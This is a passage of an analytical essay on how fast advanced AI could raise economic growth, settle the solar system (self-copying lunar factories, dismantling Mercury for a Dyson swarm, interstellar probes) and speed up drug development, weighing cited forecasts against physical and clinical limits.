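*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls such scarce parts weak links. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what the computer should work on. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) notes that American growth stayed at about 2% as computing became far cheaper, although someone told in 1970 how cheap it would become might reasonably have predicted mass unemployment and an unrecognisable economy.

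How much weak links matter depends on how well one thing can replace another. Suppose people spend half their income on manufactured goods and half on care. Machines then make 100 times as many goods, while the amount of care stays the same. Output becomes

*Y* = (½ × 100<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × 1<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily people switch from one thing to another when prices change.

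| Elasticity (*σ*) | Output, compared with before | Share of spending that goes to care |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people want both in fixed proportions) | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 9% |

When *σ* is below 1, goods become so cheap that people spend nearly all their money on care, even though nobody has become better at providing it. Economists call this cost disease, and it helps explain why televisions have become cheaper while childcare has become more expensive.

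Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3 for *σ*. Part of their evidence is that computers' share of business income rose to 4.3% in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu prefer values around 0.7, citing estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how well machines replace labour. Jones and Tonetti think such estimates are too high for this purpose because they include companies handing whole tasks over to machines, which is different from one task making up for the lack of another. The evidence favours a value below 1, but nobody has observed an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

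Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (*σ*) is 0.3, unlimited free output from all cognitive work, a third of the economy, would raise GDP by less than 20%. This assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. The gain would be larger if they moved into work that machines couldn't do.

### If a few tasks are left over

Moving people to the remaining tasks matters even more when machines can do almost everything. The next table shows how much output could grow if machines did the automated tasks in practically unlimited amounts. The last three columns use a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu in which everyone moves to the remaining tasks.

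| Tasks left to people | Others idle, *σ* = 0.3 | Everyone moves, *σ* = 0 | Everyone moves, *σ* = 0.3 | Everyone moves, *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8-fold | 4-fold | 7-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | 27-fold | 100-fold |
| 5% | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 72-fold | 400-fold |

Binder argues in AI Frontiers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The estimate is cautious in assuming that nothing can replace the remaining tasks, but optimistic in assuming that displaced workers could do whatever work was left, wherever it was. If the last tasks needed rare skills or had to be done in remote mines, the gain could be much smaller.

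A 20-fold rise is also a one-off. Spread over ten years, it means growth of 35% a year, but over 40 years, less than 8%. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks, unless machines learned to do them. Binder expects that machines would have learned by then. The incentive would be strong, because cost disease would make those tasks the most expensive part of the economy. Until machines could do them, this growth could continue beyond the 20-fold point only if *σ* were above zero.

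The same formula shows why growth could stay ordinary for a long time and then rise sharply. If *σ* is 0.3 and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, growth starts at 1.4% a year and is still only 2.9% when half the tasks are left. It reaches 14% when a tenth are left and 29% when a twentieth are. So 150 years of steady growth during partial automation is weak evidence of what would happen when machines took over the last few tasks.

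In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth is slow while weak links remain but explodes if machines eventually do every task. In their faster simulation, this happens before 2060. Cunningham therefore says in *Taking AGI Literally* (2026 draft) that the weak-links papers predict modest growth because full automation is decades away in their models. This seems right, and it means the disagreement is largely about when full automation will happen. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) likewise predicts faster growth than Jones does, mainly because it expects automation sooner.

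The dates are hard to get from the model because new ideas in it help with all tasks at once. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that companies would instead aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment.

Some weak links could survive full automation, because people might want a person to do the work. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, religious services and the supervision of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think people might want this for 5–10% of today's tasks, which would still allow very large growth. They are more worried about AI that people can't trust. If human supervisors had to stay involved in a quarter of all tasks and *σ* were about a third, output could rise at most eightfold. If that rise took more than about eight years, growth wouldn't be explosive.

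Cunningham adds that a preference for human service affects who earns money more than it affects how much else the economy produces. A shortage of human singers wouldn't stop factories from building more factories. It could keep measured GDP growth low, but that would be partly a problem with GDP as a measure.

### Diminishing returns and harder ideas

Other objections apply even if machines can do everything. Samuel Hammond argues in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that models of explosive growth depend on a "knife edge". In the simplest models, doubling the machines exactly doubles output. If output rises even slightly less than that, growth eventually fades.

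Limited resources might take a very long time to slow growth much. If resources keep a 5% share of income, multiplying the number of machines by 1,000 would cut each one's output by 29%. An economy that started out growing 60% a year would then still be growing by about 42%, ignoring wear on the machines, and it would be close to Earth's energy limits. Scarce resources would therefore slow growth in the distant future but have little effect in the first few decades.

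Hammond also cites Bloom's finding that research productivity in the US halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant. He expects the returns to research to approach zero unless there is a major breakthrough. But if the number of AI researchers kept doubling every ten months, it would double more than 15 times in 13 years. Binder replies in AI Frontiers that the industrial explosion he calculates requires no research at all.

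A more interesting challenge is Thomas Philippon's finding that technology has tended to add a constant amount to productivity each year, rather than a constant percentage. In American data, that amount has changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity. Hammond thinks AI will raise the yearly amount, causing a temporary, possibly dramatic speed-up. If so, technology would improve by a shrinking percentage each year, and the 24% growth rate in Trammell and Korinek's formula wouldn't last. Self-copying machines could still produce many doublings first.

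Hammond compares AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar, whose pay is low because employers can always find more of them. Low pay is likely in an automated economy, but it doesn't imply low output. Each extra worker adds little when the number of buildings and machines is fixed, but robots could build more of both. Cunningham complains that Hammond never directly addresses the increase in the supply of labour, and I think that's fair.

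Cunningham's calculation starts with 100 million AI workers in the US, doubling every year. He says doubling the total supply of labour would raise output by a third, but his assumptions imply almost 60%, since labour has a two-thirds share and 2<sup>2/3</sup> is 1.59. As companies built more equipment for the extra workers, output would come to double every year too.

### Would people want so much more?

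Hammond's argument about demand is harder to answer with a growth model. He thinks that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as happened with China's empty new cities. Even rich people can consume only so much, because they have only 24 hours a day. The comedian Jay Leno, for example, owns far more cars than he can drive, so Hammond considers them more like savings than consumption.

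Trammell and Korinek's analysis of saving gives a way to estimate how satisfied people would have to be. If people choose how much to save, consumption grows at a rate of

(*r* − *δ*) / *η*

where *r* is the return on investment, *δ* is how much people discount the future each year, and *η* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose machines return 60% a year and people discount the future by 2%. If *η* is 2, doubling people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to them, and consumption grows by 29% a year. For growth to be as low as 3%, *η* would have to be almost 20, and doubling consumption would make an extra dollar worth roughly a millionth as much.

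People are far from that point now. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling a year, that growth would take only about three and a half years. Demand could weaken after that if *η* rose as people got richer, a possibility the calculation leaves out. Even then, governments might want more weapons, and some owners might want power more than goods. Limited demand is therefore unlikely to prevent the first few doublings, but could plausibly slow later ones.

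### Slow adoption

Full automation means that machines could do every job, but people might take a long time to start using them. Cunningham considers an economy that closes half the gap between its actual and potential output every 20 years, which he regards as very slow. If potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times its starting level after five years. Closing 3.5% of the gap, which takes a year at this rate, then adds as much output as the whole economy produced at the start. From then on, actual output nearly doubles each year and stays about four years behind potential output.

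This works only if potential output keeps doubling whether or not anyone uses the new machines. But in an industrial explosion, machines have to be in use before they can build more machines. If each new batch had to wait for customers, and half of the waiting machines were put to work every 20 years, the economy would grow by only about 15% a year instead of doubling. If half were put to work every two years, it would grow by 41% a year.

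The delay would probably be much shorter than 20 years for the machines that matter most. A robot manufacturer could put its own robots to work in its next factory without persuading anyone else to buy them. Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways, since employers already know how to give people jobs. He notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet. But software is easier to adopt than robots, and a hospital or building site might take years to reorganise around machines. Slow adoption could hold back large parts of the economy while a smaller, fully automated part still grew quickly.

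### Regulation and choosing to go slowly

Governments could limit the size of AI training runs, restrict the data companies may use, or require people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because they would have to last for decades and apply almost everywhere. They compare the rules to England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and merchants from exporting certain machines. Many workers left anyway, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and Parliament eventually repealed both bans.

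A country that wanted to stop an industrial explosion would have some advantages England lacked. Steelworks and power stations are much harder to hide than blueprints, and only one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. These advantages would shrink as AI became cheaper to train and more countries learned to make the hardware.

According to Moorhouse, Binder finds that yearly doubling is possible even under heavy regulation. That may be true of ordinary safety and planning rules, which American factories already follow, but not of rules intended to keep robots out.

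Binder mainly argues that restraint would be unstable. If one US state banned robots, investors would build in a neighbouring one. If the US banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting.

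This argument is good against one country holding back alone, but weaker against a joint agreement. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and hasn't stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. But eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have them. An equally imperfect agreement on robots could delay an industrial explosion by decades, although a single country that refused to join might be able to start one.

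A reader of Moorhouse objected that Binder shows what is possible but not what is likely. This objection applies especially to politics, because input-output tables contain no information about what governments will allow. Several small chances of failure can also add up. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and rate each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, yet they put the chance of explosive growth this century, given AI that can replace human workers, at only about 50%. If nine independent objections each had a 7% chance of being right, there would be a 48% chance that at least one was.

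People who disagree about how fast AI would transform the world may want it to happen at similar speeds. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people worried about catastrophe tend to expect the transformation to take between a week and five years, and would like to stretch it to perhaps ten. Those who want to speed AI up often expect it to take 50 or 100 years and would like to cut that to 35. Growth could be explosive even if the transformation took ten years.

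## How long would settling the solar system take?

An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach Earth's limits in about a decade. It could then grow further only by using energy and materials from space. Forethought estimates that capturing all of the Sun's output would provide about a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth could. At one doubling a year, a billionfold increase would take another 30 years.

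"Settling the solar system" can mean four things. A crewed outpost is a base where astronauts live on supplies from Earth. A self-supporting settlement would survive if the supplies stopped. Robotic industry would mine and manufacture on other worlds with few people or none. A Dyson swarm would be a vast number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and catch most of its light. NASA could have an outpost by 2032 without help from superintelligence. A Dyson swarm would probably take decades even with that help, because the number of machines in space might have to double about 60 times.

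### Where each stands in late 2026

NASA flew astronauts around the Moon in spring 2026. It plans a test flight in Earth orbit in 2027 and two crewed landings in 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026). It also plans a base near the lunar South Pole, with robots exploring the area until 2029 and the first permanent equipment arriving between 2029 and 2032. Crews would then take turns living there. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Life on the moon?* gives the planned cargo as 60 tonnes from 2029 to 2032 and 150 tonnes after that. NASA announced new contracts for the base in November and still aims to have it ready by 2032, according to Dinner's *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (2026).

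Nobody has built a self-supporting settlement beyond Earth. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, hopes to have a self-sufficient city on the Moon within 10 years and thousands of people on Mars within 10 to 12, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*. His schedules have often slipped. Superintelligence might help less with this goal than with the others. A settlement has to raise children to replace its founders. Nobody knows whether children can grow up healthy in the Moon's gravity, which is one-sixth of Earth's, and finding out would take about 20 years.

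Robotic industry in space exists only as plans and small demonstrations. Musk told investors in August that SpaceX would build satellite factories on the Moon, staffed largely by robots (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). He has also predicted that industry on the Moon and Mars will more than double each year until it reaches natural limits (Rochefort, 2026, *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*). In one NASA demonstration, three robots took 100 hours to assemble a shed-sized shelter from 256 ready-made blocks (Freethink, *NASA tests autonomous space robots for off-world construction*). The engineers hope that future robots will use blocks made from lunar material.

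No part of a Dyson swarm exists, so the evidence about it consists entirely of calculations.

### Cotra's forecast and the missing estimates

Ajeya Cotra thinks superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two of taking over invention. Denain and Ho, who quote this forecast in Epoch AI's July 2026 newsletter, find it quite plausible that automated AI research would soon leave human experts far behind, but point out that almost nobody has estimated how hard it would be to build a starship.

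The proposed method has three steps. Researchers would first choose and exactly define one technology, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. They would then state what the AI can do, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. Finally, they would estimate how long those workers would need.

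This doesn't require predicting a superintelligence's ideas. If a billion AIs no better than top human experts could build something in a few years, smarter ones could too. Denain and Ho also give examples of early calculations that turned out well, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 finding that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. They admit that they picked successes. The example also illustrates the method's main weakness, since Tsiolkovsky's equation proved that spaceflight was possible but didn't show when it would happen.

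The only known public attempt that includes assumptions about AI is Binder's design for a plastic solar grid. A factory on the Moon would be a good second case, since NASA has paid for a fairly detailed design of one.

### A lunar factory that copies itself

A team at a 1980 NASA summer study designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory for the Moon (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*). After landing, robots would melt lunar soil into slabs and pave a disc 120 metres wide. They would then put up a roof of solar cells and unpack machines for refining soil, casting parts and assembling them. Setting up would take a year. The factory could then make 100 tonnes of its own components each year, using about 1.7 megawatts of power.

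If each factory built only its own copy, the number of factories would double every year. They would grow faster by working together. Two factories could build the third in half a year, three could build the fourth in a third of a year, and so on, so the time *T* in years to reach *N* factories is

*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*

For large *N* this is close to ln *N* + 0.58, so *N* doubles about every eight months. The team concluded that output could reach a million tonnes a year within ten years. These are working years, and the team's growth table counts two calendar years for each one, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. Reaching a million tonnes a year would therefore take about twenty calendar years. The team chose one year per copy as a trial value, checked that the machines' estimated weights were consistent with it, and called the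 numbers crude.

Denain and Ho's method gives a rough estimate of the time needed to make the first copy. Suppose AI designs things ten times as fast as human engineers, and robots can use tools as well as people can. The NASA team wanted technology that a dedicated programme could plausibly develop in two decades. If half of that is thinking and half is building and testing, AI would cut the thinking from ten years to one. If robots working around the clock cut the building and testing from ten years to five, the design would be ready in six years. Setting up the factory and making the first copy would take four more calendar years, for a total of ten.

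The even split between thinking and testing is a guess, but if it is roughly right, speeding up testing further would save more time than speeding up thinking further. AI that thought 100 times as fast as people, instead of ten times, would save only another 11 months. Halving the testing time again would save two and a half years.

Delivering the seed wouldn't be the main obstacle. Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon* estimates that delivery now costs about a million dollars per kilogram, or $100 billion for the seed. According to The Space Review, NASA expects to pay at least $10 billion for the stage of its base that includes 150 tonnes of cargo. At that price, the seed would cost about $7 billion to deliver, or more if the stage runs over budget.

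### Sixty-one doublings and one long journey

The planet Mercury is the usual source of material for a Dyson swarm, because it is rich in metal and close to the Sun. It weighs about 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, or 3.3 × 10¹⁸ times as much as the seed. The number of doublings from one to the other is

log₂(3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61.5

The first machines also have to get there. NASA's MESSENGER probe took six and a half years to enter orbit around Mercury, because it saved fuel by flying past other planets on the way. The next table adds this travel time to the time the doublings take.

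| Doubling time | From seed to Mercury's mass | Including the journey | Share of time spent travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 123 years | 130 years | 5% |
| 1 year | 61.5 years | 68 years | 10% |
| 6 months | 31 years | 37 years | 17% |
| 1 month | 5 years | 12 years | 56% |
| 2 weeks | 2.4 years | 9 years | 73% |

Unless the doubling time is very short, it largely determines how long settlement takes. A civilisation able to double its industry every month could probably supply the fuel for a direct flight to Mercury, which takes under four months, so travel time is unlikely to matter much in any row.

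Travel matters more elsewhere. The Moon is only about three days away, and a missed launch usually means waiting a few weeks. In one example from SpacePolicyOnline, the launch window closed on 6 April and reopened on 30 April. Good opportunities to fly to Mars come only every 26 months, and the trip takes seven to nine months, so a Martian factory that lacked one essential part could stand idle for more than two years. Voyager 2 took twelve years to reach Neptune, and it didn't have to slow down to stop there. If settlement means having industry around every planet, the outer planets might take longer than the Dyson swarm in the table's last two rows.

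### Making every part in space

Freitas and Gilbreath use the word "closure" for how much of itself a factory can make. Earlier studies found that space factories could make 90–96% of what they needed by weight, although those factories made other products rather than copies of themselves. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

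Lunar soil is about 41% oxygen, 20% silicon, 13% iron and 7% aluminium, but it contains only 14 parts per million of copper, so getting a kilogram of copper would take about 75 tonnes of soil. The NASA team calculated that a factory made from only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of its own weight, while one that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000. Either could get at least 90% of its materials from 14 kilograms or less, so the team suggested that importing the last few per cent might be cheaper.

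That is sensible for a lunar base but wouldn't work for a Dyson swarm. Musk hopes that SpaceX's Starship rocket will eventually launch a million tonnes into orbit each year, according to Kovac. If all of this cargo were parts for lunar factories that imported 5% of their weight, it would be enough for 20 million tonnes of new factories a year. Factories that started from the seed and doubled every year would reach that size after fewer than 18 of the 61.5 doublings. If they imported only 0.1%, they would get through 23 doublings. Each halving of the imported share adds only one more doubling, so the factories would eventually have to make everything themselves.

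Chips would be the hardest part. The NASA team set aside about three tonnes for machines that make electronics, but just one of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines weighs more than the entire seed. On the Moon, simpler chips could control motors and furnaces while AI on Earth made most of the decisions, since a signal takes less than three seconds to make the round trip. But a signal to Mercury and back can take more than twenty minutes, so machines there would need to make more decisions themselves.

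A bigger seed might solve the problem. If Starship reached a million tonnes a year, it could launch a 100,000-tonne seed in about five weeks, and starting with that much equipment would also save ten doublings. It is unclear whether that is big enough. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the size of the smallest set of machines able to make all its own parts was unknown, and that size may be the most useful number for Denain and Ho's researchers to estimate.

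### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives a schedule for dismantling Mercury. Machines would mine the planet, throw the material into space with electromagnetic launchers and turn it into solar collectors. The collectors would beam power back to the mines, which could then launch material faster.

The schedule depends on five assumptions. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power. A tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet, and half of the material is suitable for making collectors. Turning that half into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.

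With these numbers, the first square kilometre of panels would lift enough material in five years for nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors. After six rounds of such growth, the collectors would more than cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. The full calculation gives 31 years and 85 days to dismantle the planet, with most of the material leaving in the last four years. Because of the five-year delay, the last collectors wouldn't start work until about year 36.

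The five-year delay affects the total time more than anything else in the schedule. If it were six months, the same assumptions would give a total of roughly five or six years. Armstrong and Sandberg note that solar efficiency changes the result little.

The calculation tracks energy and leaves out most of the equipment. If the collectors multiply 700-fold in five years, the mines, refineries and launchers have to keep up, and building them takes more than extra power. The schedule implies one doubling about every eight months, which is at the slow end of Binder's range for an economy on Earth that used the best existing methods. The assumed pace is therefore reasonable if robots can work as well on Mercury as they do on Earth.

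### The heat problem

Launching a planet's material into space produces a lot of waste heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it. A surface of area *A* at temperature *T* radiates a power of *P* = *σAT*⁴, where *σ* is a physical constant. The blogger thequantummilkman uses this formula in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* to show that sending all of the Sun's power to Mercury would heat its surface to about 97,000 kelvin (K).

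Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule would need much less power than that, but still too much. Lifting nearly the whole planet in four years takes an average of about 1.4 × 10²² watts. If the work left an equal amount of heat behind, the surface would reach about 7,600 K, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K.

The machines would have to work more slowly or lift less. The next table assumes, as the blogger does, that half of the energy used on Mercury becomes heat:

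| Surface temperature | Time to lift all of Mercury | Time to lift 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K (the best heat-resistant material melts) | 53 years | 11 months |
| 3,000 K (iron and rock boil) | 170 years | 3 years |
| 2,000 K (iron and rock melt) | 850 years | 14 years |
| 1,000 K | 13,600 years | 230 years |

Only the bottom row is believable for machines standing on solid ground, so the 31-year schedule doesn't work as written. But a Dyson swarm doesn't need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg divided half of Mercury's mass by the area to be covered, which gave iron sheets half a millimetre thick. They suggested the real collectors would be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The film alone, without the struts, would need only 0.2% of Mercury, which machines could lift in about 45 years at 1,000 K.

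Asteroids are another possible source of material. They have weak gravity and are spread out, so they lose heat easily. The whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, but half of it would be enough for collectors three or four times as heavy as the bare film. Moving the material much closer to the Sun would take years per trip, though many loads could travel at once. Because of heat, a Dyson swarm within ten years looks very unlikely if its material comes from Mercury, but one within a century remains possible.

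### Probes to other stars

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted the swarm as a power source for launching self-copying probes to other galaxies. Giant launchers near the Sun would accelerate the probes, so each one would have to carry only enough fuel to stop. The fuel it needs follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

Δ*v* = *c* tanh((*u*/*c*) ln(*m*₀/*m*₁))

Here Δ*v* is the speed the probe has to lose, *c* is the speed of light, *u* is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the probe's mass before and after braking. A fusion rocket's exhaust might reach 8.4% of the speed of light. A probe stopping from 80% of the speed of light would then have to weigh about 450 kilograms at launch for every gram that arrives.

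For this reason, the energy needed depends heavily on the mass of the payload, the part of the probe that arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 30 grams, including an AI and robot arms, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree. Launching probes to every galaxy within reach would then take at most six hours of the Sun's output. With a 500-tonne payload, as in a cautious 1980 design, it would take between about 750 and 11,400 years of that output. They consider their assumptions about dust between galaxies and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the plan.

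Launching one interstellar probe would be much easier. A 35-tonne craft launched at half the speed of light would need about as much energy as humanity now uses in a year and a half, assuming half the launcher's energy is lost. An economy that had doubled ten times could supply that in about 13 hours. The energy needed therefore doesn't make Cotra's forecast absurd, and AI might finish a design within a year or two. Proving that the design works would take longer, because a probe travelling at half the speed of light would need eight and a half years to reach the nearest star, and its first signal from there would take more than four years to return.

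### Who would own it, and who would want it?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or planets as territory. Since 2015, the United States has let its companies own the materials they extract in space, but countries disagree about whether such laws fit the treaty. The treaty was not written with the removal of a planet in mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that an intelligence explosion would set off races to grab resources in space, and want governments to start designing a legal framework for property claims now. The United States and China are already interested in the same landing sites near the lunar South Pole, according to Live Science's *73 moon landings*.

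Unclear ownership could deter investors, but it could also make them hurry, because a head start is so valuable when industry doubles every year. So the law will probably affect who settles space more than how long settlement takes, unless governments agree on a ban and can enforce it.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that expansion into space needs only one determined group with enough energy, so a Dyson swarm could be built even if hardly anyone wanted one. Some people would want to spread life or escape from a government, and others would go to stop a rival from getting there first.

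This is convincing for small probes but less so for a swarm around our own Sun. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the builders could easily leave a gap for it. But everyone on Earth would have to trust them to keep the gap open, and the builders would control vastly more energy than everybody else combined. Other countries would have good reason to stop the project while it was small. They would also lose little by delaying it for a century, because the Sun will shine for about five billion more years.

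## How long would it take to end disease and ageing?

Medicine needs only a tiny fraction of the energy and metal that a Dyson swarm needs, so a fast-growing economy could soon supply enough. The main delays come from waiting for living bodies to fall ill, respond to drugs and grow old.

Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since about 1950, yet it still kills more than a million people a year. Having a treatment for every disease is therefore a much easier goal than making disease rare everywhere. Slowing ageing, so that people become frail later, would be a further step. Stopping it would mean that the risk of death no longer rose with age. Most of the shortest forecasts are about having treatments for most diseases, rather than all.

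### Inventing a cure and delivering it

The official end of smallpox came 184 years after Jenner's vaccine, but for most of that time nobody was trying to eradicate the disease worldwide. Once the World Health Organization began its intensive campaign in 1967, using a vaccine that was already old, it took about ten years to reach the last natural case, in 1977. Smallpox was also easy to eradicate, because it infected only people and its rash made patients easy to find. Malaria is harder because mosquitoes spread it, and so is high blood pressure, which usually needs a pill every day for life.

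The number of diseases is another problem. By a common estimate, there are about 7,000 rare diseases, and 95% of them have no approved treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves roughly 50 new drugs a year. If every new drug treated a different untreated disease, covering them all would take about 130 years, or 13 years at ten times the pace. But one drug might sometimes treat many diseases. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, proposes looking for mechanisms that several diseases share.

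### From an idea to a patient

Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) puts the average time to develop a drug at 12–15 years. The trial sizes and lengths in the next table are FDA figures from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Step | Typical time | What more intelligence could shorten | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
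| Finding what drives a disease | Years, sometimes decades | Reasoning and choosing experiments | Cells and animals have to respond |
| Designing a molecule | Months to a few years | Nearly all of it | Short laboratory checks |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1–3 years | Planning and analysis | Animals have to live with the drug for months |
| Phase I: is it safe? (20–100 people) | Several months | Recruitment and paperwork | Side effects have to appear |
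| Phase II: does it seem to work? (up to several hundred patients) | Several months to 2 years | Finding patients likely to respond | The disease has to improve or get worse |
| Phase III: is it better than the alternative? (300–3,000 patients) | 1–4 years | Recruitment and data checks | The same, often for longer |
| Regulator's review | 6–12 months | Nearly all of it | Nothing biological |

The three phases take between two and six and a half years in total. Even if they take six and a half, the other steps account for more than five years, and AI could shorten much of that. If those steps took one year in total, a drug that worked would reach patients in about three to seven and a half years.

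But most drugs fail in clinical trials. About 70% move on from Phase I, 33% of those from Phase II and 25–30% of those from Phase III, so only about 6% get through all three. If researchers have to learn from each failure before they try again, two failures can easily add a decade, however quickly AI designs the next molecule.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known argument for fast progress is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei predicts that powerful AI would fit the next 50–100 years of biological progress into 5–10 years. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and has no body but can direct people and laboratory robots. This is close to top-expert AI, so the 5–10 years would probably start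 before full automation of labour.

Amodei doesn't think intelligence alone would be enough. Biological processes in cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and experiments often have to be done in sequence because each depends on the last result. Sometimes the data is missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, and laws and human habits also slow progress. He expects AI to get round many of these limits eventually, perhaps by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

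His case for a tenfold speed-up rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than waiting for experiments. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, AI could work on many at once.

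This is a good argument for expecting more discoveries, but discoveries have to be turned into treatments before they help patients. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could be used as a gene-editing tool, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in 2023. If that eleven-year delay persisted, the discoveries AI made in its first five years would reach patients in years 11 to 16.

Amodei's forecast therefore depends on much faster trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. COVID vaccines worked so well that regulators authorised them within nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. The benefit was obvious in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, where 162 people who got the placebo fell ill with COVID, compared with eight who got the vaccine.

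But those 170 people fell ill within months because the virus was spreading fast. An equally effective drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease could still take many years to test, because even untreated people develop symptoms slowly.

Amodei's predictions include preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to 150. He says the list has no rigorous method behind it, and his figures for cancer are not quite consistent. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in a century. A 95% fall would take 148 years, so making a century of ordinary progress in ten years wouldn't be enough.

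Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, has a similar outlook. In April 2025 he thought AI had a good chance of curing or preventing many diseases, perhaps within a decade, according to AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future*. In a podcast interview that Hvylya reports, he said he expected a complete drug-design engine in five to ten years but considered clinical trials the harder problem. His colleague Colin Murdoch told Fortune (2025) that he hoped researchers would one day name a disease, click a button and get a drug design.

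Hassabis had expected Isomorphic's first clinical trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported. The delay came before any patient had taken one of its drugs, in the part of the process that AI should speed up most, though a one-year delay doesn't refute a ten-year forecast.

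### Keys for the wrong locks

Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, also expects AI to transform medicine eventually. According to *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026), she doubts this will happen fast because she thinks biologists don't yet understand disease well enough for a clever AI to find cures in what they already know. AI has become good at designing drug molecules, but often for the wrong biological targets.

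Designing a protein that attaches to a chosen target has become much easier. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, Claude designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets, each of which would once have taken a specialist weeks or months. But few molecules that bind to a target become drugs. Databases list more than a million molecules that bind to something in the body, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. A drug also has to reach the right tissue, do little harm and, above all, act on something that drives the disease.

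Shaywitz co-wrote *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by the chemist Andreas Bender. The review uses a model of drug development to compare equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates. In that model, raising success rates around Phase II would help most. Much AI research goes into earlier steps, where good data are easier to find.

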